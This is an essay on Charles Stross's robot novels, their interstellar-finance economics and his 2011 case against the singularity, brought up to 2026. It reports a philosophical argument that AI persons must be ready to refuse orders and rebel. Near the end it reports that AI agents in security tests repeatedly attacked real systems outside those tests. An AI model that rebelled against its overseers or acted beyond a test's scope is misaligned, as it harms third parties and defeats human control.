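A defender of Petersen could reply that people also sacrifice themselves for children or causes, and nobody assumes they undervalue their lives. But most of these people could have come to care about something else. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the servant can change its mind. Adam Bales, in "Against Willing Servitude" (2025), argues that designing AIs with moral status to serve willingly would violate their autonomy. Schwitzgebel goes further in a 2025 paper against designing "safe" and "aligned"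 AI persons. He thinks a person with proper self-respect must be prepared to refuse orders and even to rebel, so nobody should build persons who can be relied on never to do so, however happy they are.

The law in *Saturn's Children* would recognise an injury to Freya only as damage to a company's property. Actual law has mostly considered who is responsible when an AI causes harm. Rivers (2026), in the Oxford thesis *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, argues that in some settings the law must also deal with wrongs done to robots, and her main example is sex robots.

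Freya is a better test of Petersen's view than the arbeiters, who need override chips and are plainly unwilling. She wants what her makers intended her to want, but they made her happiness depend on customers who then died out. Petersen could call this bad design and recommend giving servants wider interests, so that they could be happy without their masters. But a servant with other interests may decide to leave. Fixing Freya's problem would mean giving her much of the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza demand, and her makers could no longer be sure that she would serve.

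### What critics thought of the sex and slavery

In Boing Boing (2008), the novelist Cory Doctorow blamed the sickness of robot society on humans, who modelled it on their own. Berna Köseoğlu's *A Posthumanist Reading of Saturn's Children by Charles Stross* focuses on the conflict between the aristos and the slave-chipped workers. Köseoğlu explains that posthumanist critics hope to weaken hierarchy by no longer putting humans at the centre. The novel offers little support for this hope, because its hierarchy persists after humans are extinct.

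Other critics thought Stross had wasted a good idea. Publishers Weekly's review, *Saturn's Children* (2008), complained that sex "oozes from every page" and that the moans and gunshots made the novel's message about slavery hard to hear. In the *Baltimore City Paper*, Adrienne Martini wrote that the ideas about identity and class got lost in a convoluted plot. *And there’s a pair of chibi ninjas on my tail* (2009), written by someone who had read *Friday* three times, reports enjoying the homage but not expecting to reread Stross's novel.

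A hotel in the novel identifies as male, and Misrule (2010) objected that Stross never explains what being male means to a hotel, or whether robots have sexism or gender roles. The blog concluded that the book uses sex and power as familiar science fiction devices without examining them deeply enough.

The Bookbag's *Saturn's Children by Charles Stross* defends the premise by arguing that the whole novel depends on Freya being a sex robot. Her longing for humans does depend on it, since it would make much less sense in a robot built for other work, but this doesn't resolve Misrule's complaint about the hotel.

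The treatment of slavery has a different weakness: readers learn what Freya fears about the override chip long before they learn much about the people who already wear one. She is free when the story begins and sees the arbeiters mostly as neighbours one deck below. MacLeod liked the book but wanted more detail about how the aristos rule through companies and property. He remarked that science fiction rarely leaves a reader wanting more explanation.

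## Neptune's Brood: money and debt between the stars

Stross explains far more about property and finance in *Neptune's Brood* (2013), which is set around the year 7000. Its narrator, Krina Alizond-114, is a historian of accountancy who at one point warns readers that she is about to bore them to death with a planet's political economy. She is a metahuman. Metahumans are descended from the robots in *Saturn's Children* and have spread to hundreds of star systems.

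Their starships cruise at about 1% of the speed of light, so even the nearest star is more than four centuries away. In notes on the novel reposted in P2P Foundation's *Neptune's Brood*, Stross estimated that one mission would cost about a year's output of a whole solar system, or roughly $50 trillion in today's terms. He equated that with five or six years of American output, but in 2014 $50 trillion was closer to three years' worth. A ship therefore carries only a skeleton crew, who build a laser beacon when they arrive. Everyone else travels as data and wakes up in a new body.

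Stross wanted to know who would pay for interstellar colonization. He thought that without an economic reason to go, only religious fanatics would found colonies. His solution was to invent a system of fast, medium and slow money.

| Money | What it is | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Cash | Within one local economy |
| Medium | Durable assets, such as buildings, space elevators and terraforming projects | Within one star system, over decades or centuries |
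| Slow | A digital currency backed by the debts of interstellar colonies | Between star systems |

Cash is no use between stars because it may be worthless by the time anyone can spend it. Property is also risky, since a house 10 light years away may have burned down. Slow money keeps its value but is hard to spend. In the opening chapter of *Neptune's Brood (Excerpt)* (Stross, 2013), Krina arrives at Taj Beacon station with 7.02 slow dollars. A tenth of a slow cent would rent a palace for a month. When she changes a couple of slow cents into cash, she loses 92% of their official value, because full settlement through the issuing bank would take nearly a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

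### A thirty-year payment

A slow-money payment needs three banks in three star systems. Bank A cannot pay bank B until bank C has signed the transaction. Stross's notes give this rule without listing the messages, but the following order fits it, if the three systems are all 10 light years apart:

1. In year 0, A signs an offer that identifies the money and sends it to B.
2. In year 10, B receives the offer, countersigns it and sends it on to C.
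3. In year 20, C checks its records. If A has not already spent the money, C signs the transaction and sends a confirmation to both sides.
4. In year 30, the confirmation arrives and B can spend the money.

The payment has moved 10 light years in 30 years, at a third of the speed of light. Krina's billion seconds would match a bank about 10.5 light years away. Stross sets the maximum at a third of light speed, which is correct only if C is at least as far from B as A is. If C were 2 light years from B, B would receive its confirmation after 14 years.

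The third bank, C, prevents double spending, which means paying two people with the same money. Without C, A could send the same slow dollars to B and to a fourth bank in the opposite direction, and the two victims, 20 light years apart, would need decades to discover the fraud. C would receive both claims and sign only one. Each slow dollar must have a single bank that keeps its record, since otherwise A could use a different bank for each victim.

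The delay also discourages panics. In a bank run, the first customers to hear bad news withdraw their money before the others know. In the novel, news travels three times as fast as slow money, so holders can learn of a crisis 10 light years away long before anybody there finishes moving funds. According to Strange Horizons, this is why people trust slow money enough to hold interstellar debts in it. But the delay protects only settlement, so frightened owners could still sell their slow money locally for whatever cash they could get, as Krina does, and its price would collapse at once.

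If B could have earned 5% a year, waiting thirty years for this safety costs it the chance to more than quadruple its money. Krina describes the system as "permanently balanced on the edge of a liquidity crisis", meaning that rich people and whole planets can run out of money they can spend. She also calls slow money theft-proof because the owner's mind signs it, but she still hides her wealth on Taj Beacon, since a thief could kidnap the mind.

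### Why slow money isn't Bitcoin

The characters call their money bitcoin. Stross wrote the book in 2011, when Bitcoin was obscure, and he later said he used the name to tell readers that the money was a networked digital currency. In his notes he compares slow money to DigiCash, David Chaum's electronic money of the 1990s, rather than to Bitcoin. With DigiCash, a bank signs each coin and checks that nobody has already spent it.

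Bitcoin has no such bank. Its computers add a batch of payments to a shared record about every ten minutes, and if two versions of the record conflict, they keep the one that took more computing work. That would fail between stars. A computer 10 light years away would always be about 526,000 batches behind, so each star system would go on building its own version. The system with less computing power could then lose decades of payments when the other's record arrived.

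Slow money also differs from Bitcoin in its supply, because colonies create it by borrowing, whereas Bitcoin's rules cap the number of coins. An economy that grows by 1% a year for a thousand years ends up about 21,000 times larger. With a fixed amount of money, prices would fall in proportion, so a colony's debt would remain the same share of its output and growth would not make it easier to repay.

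Stross disliked the real Bitcoin for related reasons. Its price rose from $13.50 to over $1,000 during 2013, according to Gizmodo's *Is Bitcoin evil or just dumb?*, and that December he published a blog post saying he wanted it to die in a fire. According to Pickens's *Why Charles Stross Wants Bitcoin To Die In a Fire*, he thought the existing financial system was bad but Bitcoin was worse, because the cap on its supply makes it deflationary. In a passage that Gruber (2013) quotes, Stross also says Bitcoin looks like a political weapon against central banks, designed to stop states from collecting taxes and monitoring transactions. He compares libertarianism to Leninism, calling both consistent theories that would work only if people were much simpler than they are.

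The economist Paul Krugman quoted the post in one of his own, "Bitcoin Is Evil", and *Bitcoin Magazine* replied that Stross had missed what was revolutionary about the technology. Stross did not change his mind, and in 2018 he called Bitcoin mining "a vast distributed summoning ritual", in a remark that Willison collected.

### Krugman's two theorems

Krugman wrote about money between the stars long before Stross did. In July 1978 he wrote *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a short paper he described as "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject", and an economics journal published it 32 years later (Krugman, 2010). The paper starts from the relativistic effect that clocks on a fast ship run slow, so the crew and the people at home disagree about how long a voyage takes. A merchant who borrows to buy a cargo needs to know how many years of interest to count.

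His first theorem says that when two planets share a frame of reference, merchants should calculate interest by the planets' clocks and not by the ship's. The reason is opportunity cost. Instead of sending a cargo, the merchant could have bought a bond at home, and the bond grows at the same rate whatever the ship's clock shows. If a one-way trip takes N years by the planets' clocks and the interest rate is r, a round trip is worth making only if

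revenue ≥ (cost of ship + cost of cargo) × (1 + r)^(2N)

Suppose the planets are 8 light years apart and the ship travels at 80% of the speed of light. A round trip takes 20 years by the planets' clocks. At 5% interest, a merchant who spends a million must bring home goods worth 2.65 million (1.05^20 = 2.65) to match the return on a bond. The crew age only 12 years, but a merchant who calculated interest over those 12 years would settle for 1.8 million, much less than the bond would have returned.

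In Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether someone could leave a penny in the bank, take a very fast flight and come home a billionaire. At 5% interest, the penny would need about 520 years on Earth to grow that much, but the trip could be as short for the traveller as fuel allowed. This is consistent with Krugman's theorem, because the bank calculates interest in Earth years. Metahumans don't need a fast ship, since a mind sent by laser experiences no time on the way.

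Under the second theorem, competition will make interest rates equal on two planets if people can hold assets on both. Krugman imagines an investor on a planet called Trantor (a name from Isaac Asimov) who ships goods to Earth, puts the proceeds into Earth bonds for some years, then buys Earth goods and ships them home. This must earn as much as holding Trantor bonds throughout, or everyone would choose whichever paid better. The prices of the goods already cover interest for the years in transit, so the returns can only be equal if the two planets' bonds pay the same rate.

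Relativity hardly matters to Stross's starships, because at 1% of light speed a crew ages only about 18 days less than people at home over a thousand years. Interest matters much more. A cargo that travelled 10 light years and back would be away for two thousand years, and at 5% annual interest the merchant would need to multiply her money by about 2 × 10⁴², so nobody ships goods.

The same arithmetic applies to colonies, which cannot earn anything until the ship arrives. At 5% a year, a debt would grow by a factor of about 10²¹ during a thousand-year flight, and no colony could repay it. Slow money therefore has to carry almost no interest. Krina gives the rate as 0.001% and says it "really racks up over a few centuries". If she means 0.001% a year, she is wrong, because a debt would grow by only 0.3% in three hundred years and take about 69,000 years to double.

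Rates this low are hard to reconcile with the second theorem. Anyone who bought Krina's slow cents at a 92% discount and waited 32 years for full settlement would earn about 8.3% a year, so lending at 0.001% looks foolish. The novel explains part of the gap. Krugman's theorem assumes competition, but the owners of Taj Beacon scheme to stop anyone else in the system from building a beacon, and they can charge travellers whatever they like.

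### Colonies that owe their existence

A new colony starts off owing the cost of its founding, then borrows more. The crew cannot do everything themselves, so they pay skilled people elsewhere to send copies of their minds. Krina says a colony can take millennia to bring its payments into balance.

The quickest way for a colony to get out of debt is to found more colonies. The new colonies will owe it money, and it can issue slow money backed by that debt, much as banks create new money by making loans. Strange Horizons points out that colonisation therefore speeds up over time, as each colony passes its debt on to the next.

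This resembles a pyramid scheme, in which early members get their money back from later ones and the last to join lose everything. Like a pyramid scheme, it would eventually run out of new members, because the number of debtors grows exponentially while the number of stars within reach grows only with the cube of the distance travelled. If every colony founded another each thousand years, there would be about a thousand colonies after 10,000 years, and ships travelling at 1% of light speed could have reached some 17,000 stars. After 17,000 years there would have to be 131,000 colonies, but only about 80,000 stars would be within reach. Krina's civilisation is about 5,000 years old, so most of its bankers can ignore the problem.

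The economist Robin Hanson, in *Financing Starships* on Overcoming Bias, doubted that the scheme would work even for a while. Krugman and another economist, Alex Tabarrok, had praised the book's economics, and Hanson had found nobody criticising them. He asked what investors would receive apart from shares in further starships, since he thought news, films and inventions sent home by laser would not cover the cost. He expected the real income to come from people in crowded systems, who would pay a great deal to move somewhere with room to grow. Colonies would then sell passage instead of paying immigrants to come, and investors could get their money back where they had lent it, without needing banks in three systems.

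One of his readers replied that if slow money collapsed, the worlds it had paid for would still exist, whereas a Ponzi scheme leaves nothing behind. That is true, and it makes the system less of a swindle for the colonists than for the lenders, who would have to pay for the journey to a planet 50 light years away before they could live there.

Hanson also thought that investors would do better at home, because the systems in the novel still have plenty of room to grow and a starship would be obsolete long before it arrived if technology kept improving. Another reader suggested that starship engines have stopped improving. Stross had said something similar about aircraft in a public conversation with Krugman at the 2009 World Science Fiction Convention in Montreal. According to the transcript, *Charlie Stross, Paul Krugman Discuss the Future* (Peripatetic Entrepreneur, 2009), he said that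 airliners had stopped getting faster because each gain in speed took disproportionately more energy. This is a good answer to the point about obsolete ships, but it doesn't explain why anyone would wait millennia for a return that they could get in decades from an empty moon in their own system.

Hanson doesn't ask why a colony would repay its debts. Krina says that starships cost too much for anyone to profit from invasion, so a creditor cannot send a fleet to collect, and a mature colony that no longer needs loans has little to fear from losing its credit. The third bank may give such a colony a reason to repay, because if other systems refused to sign a defaulter's transactions, it could not spend its slow money or sell the debts of its own colonies.

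### Atlantis and the faster-than-light fraud

Two thousand years before the story, a colony called Atlantis stopped communicating, and two expeditions sent to find out why also went silent. A depression followed. Krina's search for her missing sister Ana is tied to the discovery that Atlantis was at the centre of a fraud that made the fortune of their mother, the banker Sondra Alizond.

As Kirkus Reviews' *Neptune's Brood* describes it, investors believed that the colony would develop a faster-than-light drive. The colony collapsed, but the debt survived.

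The faster-than-light drive was good bait because a working one would ruin slow money. It could also break causality, but the financial damage would come first. Someone who could cross 10 light years in a month could hear about a collapse in one system, fly to the next and sell her claims there almost ten years before the news arrived. Once everyone had these ships, payments could settle in weeks and ordinary cash would do. New colonies would cost much less, and the old ones would have little reason to keep paying a debt based on the price of a starship.

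Even a sceptical investor might therefore put money into the drive as insurance. Someone with 1,000 slow dollars who saw a 1% chance of losing them all could reasonably pay about ten for a stake that would cover the loss. The richest people have the most to insure, so they are the best victims.

Distance then makes fraud hard to investigate. The third bank checks that the money is unspent, but not that the colony is doing what it promised. An auditor can travel by laser only if somebody at the other end runs a receiver, so a colony that switches off its beacon has centuries before an auditor can arrive by ship.

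If the fraud ends suddenly, it can also leave behind unfinished payments that only some of the banks have signed. According to TV Tropes, Krina hunts for these as buried treasure. The one she is after is the Atlantis Carnet, an incomplete transfer of an enormous sum. Krina has stolen one half from Sondra's bank, Ana has found the other, and Sondra has sent an assassin after Krina. In his Los Angeles Review of Books review, *Neptune's Brood by Charles Stross*, the novelist Paul McAuley found the final confrontation with Sondra cursory but the ending clever. The pirates who capture Krina on the way are insurance underwriters, and they closely resemble the accountants in the Eschaton novel that Stross never wrote.

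When the sisters put the halves together, Ana says the money is almost impossible to spend. A tiny fraction would keep Krina in luxury for ever, and only founding a new solar system or two would use up the rest. Colonies can therefore be funded by people with more money than they could ever use, as well as by debtors trying to repay. This partly answers Hanson, because people that rich might not care that an empty moon pays better.

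The book ends with a technological breakthrough that destroys slow money without stopping interstellar travel. Strange Horizons called this the easy way out, because the plot had seemed to offer a choice between an unjust financial system and no more colonies. Stross wasn't happy with the ending either, and wrote that he had run out of time.

### Born in debt

Stross ran out of time partly because, midway through the first draft, he read *Debt: The First 5,000 Years* (2011) by the anthropologist David Graeber and threw away half of what he had written of the first half. Graeber argued that debt came before both money and barter, whereas economics textbooks often say that people bartered until somebody invented money. In his account, neighbours in small communities remember what they owe one another and have no need to swap goods on the spot, while barter appears among people who are used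 to money when a monetary system breaks down.

Stross had already invented the three speeds of money. He credited Graeber with giving him a way to think about why anyone would found a colony, and opened the novel with a quotation from *Debt*.

Debt also exists within families. Metahumans reproduce by copying a personality, altering it and giving it a new body, as Kara.Reviews' *Neptune's Brood* explains. The new person must then work off the cost of her creation. Krina needed decades to repay Sondra, with interest. She insists that she and her sisters were not harshly exploited, but she sounds like someone who has never known anything else. According to *Russell Letson reviews Charles Stross* (2013), even the artificial cells of a metahuman's body owe one another debts.

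In Graeber's account, neighbours can forgive a debt, or deliberately leave it unpaid to stay on good terms. Krina's debt is a legal sum that she never agreed to owe. Most of a colony's citizens are in the same position, since the founders borrowed the money centuries before those citizens existed.

The successors to humanity in *Neptune's Brood* are manufactured people who have kept human banking and made it worse. The posthuman economy of *Accelerando* shuts humans out because they cannot follow it, but a human accountant could learn Krina's. *Strange Horizons* and Hanson both complained that the metahumans are too much like people of today, and it is hard to believe that minds which can be copied and edited would change so little in five thousand years. One disturbing exception is the assassin that follows Krina to Taj Beacon. It looks human and has human memories, but its maker left out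 any sense of self, believing that consciousness would get in the way of the job.

Biological humans hardly matter to this economy. The publisher's blurb says they are extinct for the fourth time, but a travel agent in the first chapter mentions some in the system Krina came from. Metahumans call them the Fragile, or "meatsacks", and a church keeps trying to spread them to the stars, where they die in large numbers. Krina, who wants to leave Taj Beacon without showing her money, takes a job looking after the meat on one of the church's ships.

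## Stross's case against the singularity

In June 2011, the year he wrote *Neptune's Brood*, Stross published the essay *Three arguments against the singularity* on his blog. Some readers of *Accelerando* had taken him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot", but he summarized his view of the singularity as "Santa Claus doesn't exist". He admits in the essay that he can't disprove any of the three ideas he doubts: an AI that quickly turns itself into a god, mind uploading, and the suggestion that we live in a simulation. But he doesn't think they are likely.

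### What he believed earlier

Readers had some excuse for the mistake. In 2003 Stross had called himself a fellow-traveller of the Extropians. About a year later he posted an argument to their mailing list that began with a singularity close at hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, quoted it in a reply, *Timeshifting* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Stross had reasoned as follows:

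1. We are probably living close to a singularity.
2. Human existence will change radically after it, and one of the changes is that people will simulate their ancestors.
3. We are therefore probably living in one of these simulations.
4. This would explain why recent memories are clear and old ones hazy. Recording technology improved as the singularity approached, and the simulators had to guess at the rest.

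Yudkowsky objected to the last step, arguing that simulators could easily stop their subjects from noticing gaps and that ordinary neuroscience already explains why old memories fade. He also pointed out that if this was a simulation of history, the original Stross must have sent the same message. The original had hazy memories without any simulator's help, so bad recording could not explain the message even if Stross were in a simulation.

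Stross was at least half joking. He asked for someone to find the holes in his reasoning before he went mad, and complained of living in a Philip K. Dick novel. He may have been playing with his own plot, since the last *Accelerando* story was about to appear and the book is full of simulated people with gaps in their memories. Still, he could present that audience with the premise that a singularity was near without defending it, and Yudkowsky did not challenge it.

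By 2011 Stross no longer accepted the premise, but he hadn't fully rejected it. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog quoted him as saying, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." He was tired of fans who demanded to know when they could upload themselves and leave their bodies behind. He added that Moravec's writing had drawn him to transhumanism around 1990. In the essay he says that he is not an Extropian, although he had taken part in the Extropians' online discussions since the early 1990s, and he attacks the libertarian politics common among them.

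Stross seems to have gone from treating the singularity as a reasonable assumption to thinking it unlikely. His annoyance with believers explains the essay's tone more than its conclusion.

### A machine with its own goals

In Vinge's account, superhuman AI develops from human-level AI, which Stross doubts anyone will build. Human intelligence arose from human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. A company that spends a fortune on a machine wants work from it, so it will leave out the need for sleep, laziness, unstable emotions and, above all, "motivations of its own". Stross doesn't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination or a robot housekeeper that watches sport all day.

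Conscious software would also cause legal problems. Switching it off might be murder, and evolving software towards consciousness while discarding the failures might be genocide. Stross thought societies might restrict such research, as they restrict destructive experiments on human embryos.

If people did want a conscious assistant, Stross had a design for one, which he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder and used in his novel *Rule 34*. Some people with brain damage project their sense of self onto an external object. Engineers might build an AI that projects its sense of self onto its owner, so that it feels the owner's needs as its own. Stross thought it would be no more likely to turn on the owner than a person is to shoot himself in the head. Some people do shoot themselves, so the comparison is less reassuring than he intended. The design also protects only the owner, because a machine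 that put one person's needs first could rob everybody else.

Hanson replied within days in *Stross on Singularity* (Hanson, 2011), calling the essay "a bit of a rant", strong on emotion and weak on argument. Most thoughtful believers, he wrote, also expect designers to make AI helpful and to leave out human failings where they can. They disagree with sceptics about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether one project will get far ahead of the rest, and how quickly the economy will grow as a result. A company's dislike of lazy software has little bearing on these questions.

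The best objection to the first argument is that Stross treats human-level ability and human-like character as if they came together. A machine could do physics better than any physicist without getting tired or bored. He also writes of machines being "conscious and volitional" as though a machine that pursues goals must have feelings. The assassin in his later novel *Neptune's Brood* is a counterexample, since it hunts Krina without having a sense of self.

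A commenter on the essay noticed the same gap, saying that Stross had considered only self-improving AI based on a human template. The commenter also thought that any kind would be much harder to build than it sounds. Stross agreed but returned to the human template, saying that evolution may have fitted the brain so closely to running a "shaved plains ape" that nobody could easily adjust it. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI copied from a brain could quickly redesign itself, but it doesn't apply to an AI built in some other way.

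Another reader, Simon, disagreed that nobody would want to build one. He said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would do it tomorrow and "damn the consequences". A general lack of demand is weak protection if one builder is enough. The high cost is better protection, since hobbyists can't afford a data centre, but it wouldn't stop a rich company whose managers think like Simon.

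Stross was right that customers want helpful assistants without moods of their own, and AI companies do market their products that way. But he was wrong to infer that nobody would build AI as capable as a person. A customer who wants a task finished without supervision needs a machine that can plan, work around obstacles and keep going, and each of these abilities makes it less like a tool.

### Souls and uploads

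Stross thinks uploading is possible in principle, but he expects a religious war over it. An upload would seem to show that the mind is a pattern in the brain, and he offers believers two ways to take the news:

- They can keep the immortal soul. Then either the upload is a soulless imitation and the operation killed someone, or the soul has gone into the machine and is trapped there, away from God.
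- They can accept that the pattern in the brain was all there was. Then their dead parents aren't in heaven.

He expects the first to cause anger like that of the abortion debate, and the second to cause "massive cognitive dissonance" among people who believe in an afterlife.

Several readers thought he underestimated religion. One, who believed in an immortal soul, said Christians had for centuries discussed intelligent beings without souls, such as dwarfs and other mythical creatures. Others pointed out that an omnipotent God could presumably reach into a computer, and that plenty of people combine modern medicine with pilgrimages to Lourdes. Religion has also survived legal abortion. Even a serious campaign against uploading would have to succeed in every country with the necessary laboratories, including those where few people are religious.

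Another part of Stross's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on theology. He quotes Moravec's 1993 essay "Pigs in Cyberspace", which compares an uploaded human among purpose-built AIs to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. The upload has to translate everything it meets into something like a physical object before thinking about it. This takes a lot of computation, so uploads would be under pressure to strip out the human parts of themselves. Stross adds that people evolved to live in bodies among other living things, and he suspects that simulating the body and its surroundings will be harder than simulating the mind.

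*Accelerando* gives the same reason why most uploads fail in Economics 2.0. Hanson agreed that simple, unmodified uploads probably couldn't compete in the long run, but asked how long the long run would be and whether uploads would arrive before powerful AI. If near-human uploads ran the economy for even a few years, that might be long enough for a singularity.

The first commenter on the essay argued that uploads would already have human motives, good and bad, and that fast computers could run them much faster than real time. They would therefore be human-level minds with goals of their own. Stross claims in his first argument that nobody wants to manufacture such minds, but people would make uploads to live longer.

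Stross answered that computers were about to stop getting faster. Chipmakers had reached features about 20 nanometres wide and would soon hit the limit set by the size of atoms. They could stack more layers on a chip, but the layers would trap heat and each would cost at least as much as the last. These difficulties were real, but he was too confident about their effect. Chipmakers have gone well past the 20-nanometre generation, and AI companies have gained much more computing power by buying huge numbers of chips.

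The religious prediction is still untested because nobody can upload a person, or even a worm. For now, the limits of brain emulation are a much better reason than the prospect of a holy war not to expect uploads soon.

### Whether anyone would simulate us

Stross's third argument is about the simulation hypothesis, which was also the subject of the 2004 message. Nick Bostrom had argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will almost certainly die out before it becomes posthuman, posthumans will almost never simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Stross doubts that anyone capable of such a simulation would bother with ancestors as primitive as us. He also says that people inside a simulation could never prove they weren't in one.

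Hanson replied that even a rare hobby can produce many simulated people if there are enough hobbyists. If humanity eventually has 10²⁰ descendants and one in a million of them simulates a single ancestor, there would be 10¹⁴ simulated people, a thousand times the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. Stross's doubt therefore requires almost every posthuman to have no interest in simulating ancestors.

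His point about testing still holds, because Hanson's arithmetic depends on numbers that nobody can observe. But it is a reason not to believe in the simulation, and it doesn't make a singularity less likely. Someone could reject Bostrom's reasoning entirely and still expect superhuman AI within ten years. Stross concludes that none of the three ideas offers much help in living a good life, so it would be unwise to live as though they were coming in his lifetime.

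### How unlikely is unlikely?

Stross never puts a number on his doubts. Five months before his essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen had suggested how a sceptic might do so. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (Nielsen, 2011), he divides Vinge's prediction into three events. People build human-level AI within a century (A), it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent than humans (B), and this transforms the world beyond recognition (C). Since each event needs the one before it,

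P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A)

where P(B|A) means the probability of B if A has happened.

Nielsen then asks which values a reasonable person could choose for each factor. Choosing a very high or very low value would imply a deep understanding of how minds work, which he thinks nobody has.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within a century | 10–90% | 20–80% |
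| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| A transformed world, given self-improvement | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1.2–51% |

By this estimate, even a stubborn sceptic should allow a 0.2% chance, or one in 500, but that minimum partly reflects Nielsen's decision to use three steps. One of Nielsen's readers pointed out that if the last step is split into two and each half gets a range of 20–90%, the range for the whole step falls from 20–90% to 4–81%, although nothing in the world has changed. Nielsen answered that the equation holds for any number of steps. That is correct, but the reader was objecting to the guessed probabilities that go into it.

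The method is still useful for judging Stross's conclusion. Suppose he accepted a probability of about 1%, the bottom of the moderate range. Someone planning a career or a pension could reasonably ignore a 1% chance of the singularity, but a government couldn't reasonably ignore a 1% chance that machines will take over. Stross's advice therefore suits the fans who pestered him much better than it suits anyone responsible for public safety.

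Schroeder made a similar point about planning on Stross's blog that August. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (Schroeder, 2011), he described foresight as "designing against surprise" and contrasted it with relying on a default future, the one everybody assumes will happen. Planners usually draw up about four scenarios instead. The singularity had become a default future for some of Stross's readers, but a world where machines remain obedient servants can just as easily become one.

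### Fyodorov and the Torment Nexus

A week after the essay, Stross's post "Federov's Rapture" traced modern ideas about the singularity to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. Fyodorov believed that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect every dead ancestor, and to settle other worlds to make room for them. *Accelerando* contains a nasty version of this project, in which the Vile Offspring recreate the dead and dump them on Saturn.

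A user of LessWrong, a forum where many people took the singularity seriously, linked to the post but wasn't sure it amounted to more than guilt by association. Another participant asked whether Pythagoras's vegetarianism meant that all geometers must be vegetarians.

The charge is fair if Stross meant the history as a reason to think the singularity won't happen. A religious man can have a correct idea, and an engineer can reach the same idea without having heard of him. Resemblance doesn't prove influence either. Stross himself came to transhumanism through Moravec, a roboticist. But if the history shows that people believe in the singularity because it promises what religion used to promise, then their number and confidence are little evidence that it will happen.

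Otto Scharmer has since made the same comparison in an essay included in *August 2026 AI links* (2026), a personal collection of excerpts. He finds escape from the body, immortality and resurrection in Kurzweil's singularity. Scharmer had just spent a week in China, where he says nobody he talked to about AI discussed utopia or doom. One visitor's week is weak evidence, but it supports the idea that local culture affects who expects a singularity, though the machines themselves may turn out the same in China as elsewhere.

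Stross returned to the subject in a talk in Germany in November 2023, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus". The Torment Nexus comes from a joke about a company that proudly builds a horrible invention from a novel written to warn against it. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Stross says that the rich men of the technology industry read cyberpunk in their youth and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He says that science fiction writers are entertainers, and that they choose the Torment Nexus because it makes a good setting for a detective story.

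This argument is also about where ideas come from, but it has a better target because Stross is criticising how investors choose their projects. Somebody who copies an invention from a novel has chosen badly even if the invention works. The argument has no bearing on whether superhuman AI is possible.

The talk weakens Stross's 2011 argument. He argued in the essay that nobody would build a machine with its own goals because nobody would profit from it, but in the talk he said that billionaires might spend several billion dollars on a terrible idea because they liked it in a book. If he is right about the billionaires, they are Simon's half-dozen enthusiasts with enough money to build such a machine.

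### The serving hand in 2026

Stross ended the essay with a forecast, which Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* quoted on 22 June 2011. He expected no hard or slow takeoff and no exponential outburst driven by AI. People would live among "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense and respond to their needs. These machines would have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and would bring disaster only if humans had self-destructive impulses.

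This has held up well as a description of consumer products. An assistant that answers questions, writes code and tries hard to please is close to what he had in mind. But his denial of any takeoff is much harder to defend than it was in 2011.

Some of the people who run AI companies say that the singularity Stross argues against has already arrived. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk posted much the same that week, according to a Medium article excerpted in *August 2026 AI links*. Both men sell AI, and both are using the word loosely, since rapid change and impressive products aren't enough for a singularity in Vinge's sense. In a guest post on Stross's blog, quoted in *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), the writer Ramez Naam had already complained that the definition had weakened over the previous few years.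 He said that even so, the singularity was not on the immediate horizon.

Better evidence of acceleration comes from AI companies' own research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. Even allowing for large errors, the rise is hard to reconcile with a forecast of no takeoff at any speed, because AI that helps build better AI is the first stage of Vinge's process.

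Whether the process can sustain itself depends on how long each generation takes to develop. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If each takes nine-tenths as long, they would fit into ten years. If every generation takes 12 months, progress continues without accelerating, and if each is harder to develop than the last, progress slows down. Physical limits would eventually end any of these series, but the first would have produced very strange results by then.

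A share of 26% doesn't show which of these is happening. If AI did that part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. A tenfold speed-up would need AI to do at least 90% of the work. Experiments also take time on expensive computers, whoever designs them. Alberto Romero, whose essay appears in the same collection of links, believes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind doubts the method altogether. On Romero's account, Hassabis thinks self-improving coding agents would remain unreliable and generalise poorly because they still wouldn't understand the physical world.

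Someone who now puts the chance of human-level AI within the century at 90%, and keeps the moderate ranges in Nielsen's equation for the other steps, gets a 5 to 58% probability of a singularity. Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about self-improvement and its effects, which Stross's first argument barely discusses.

AI built to serve people has also turned out to be less safe than Stross expected. During 2026, AI agents taking security tests repeatedly attacked real computer systems outside the tests. By August, the programmer Simon Willison had so many cases that he created a blog tag for accidental cyberattacks (Willison, 2026).

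Cory Doctorow, who wrote *The Rapture of the Nerds* with Stross, denies that any AI "went rogue". In *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (Doctorow, 2026), he says that people in the industry have frightened themselves, like children holding torches under their chins. *No Malice In It, No Mind In It Either*, another piece in *August 2026 AI links*, describes one attack as a vast number of blind attempts made at machine speed, one of which happened to work.

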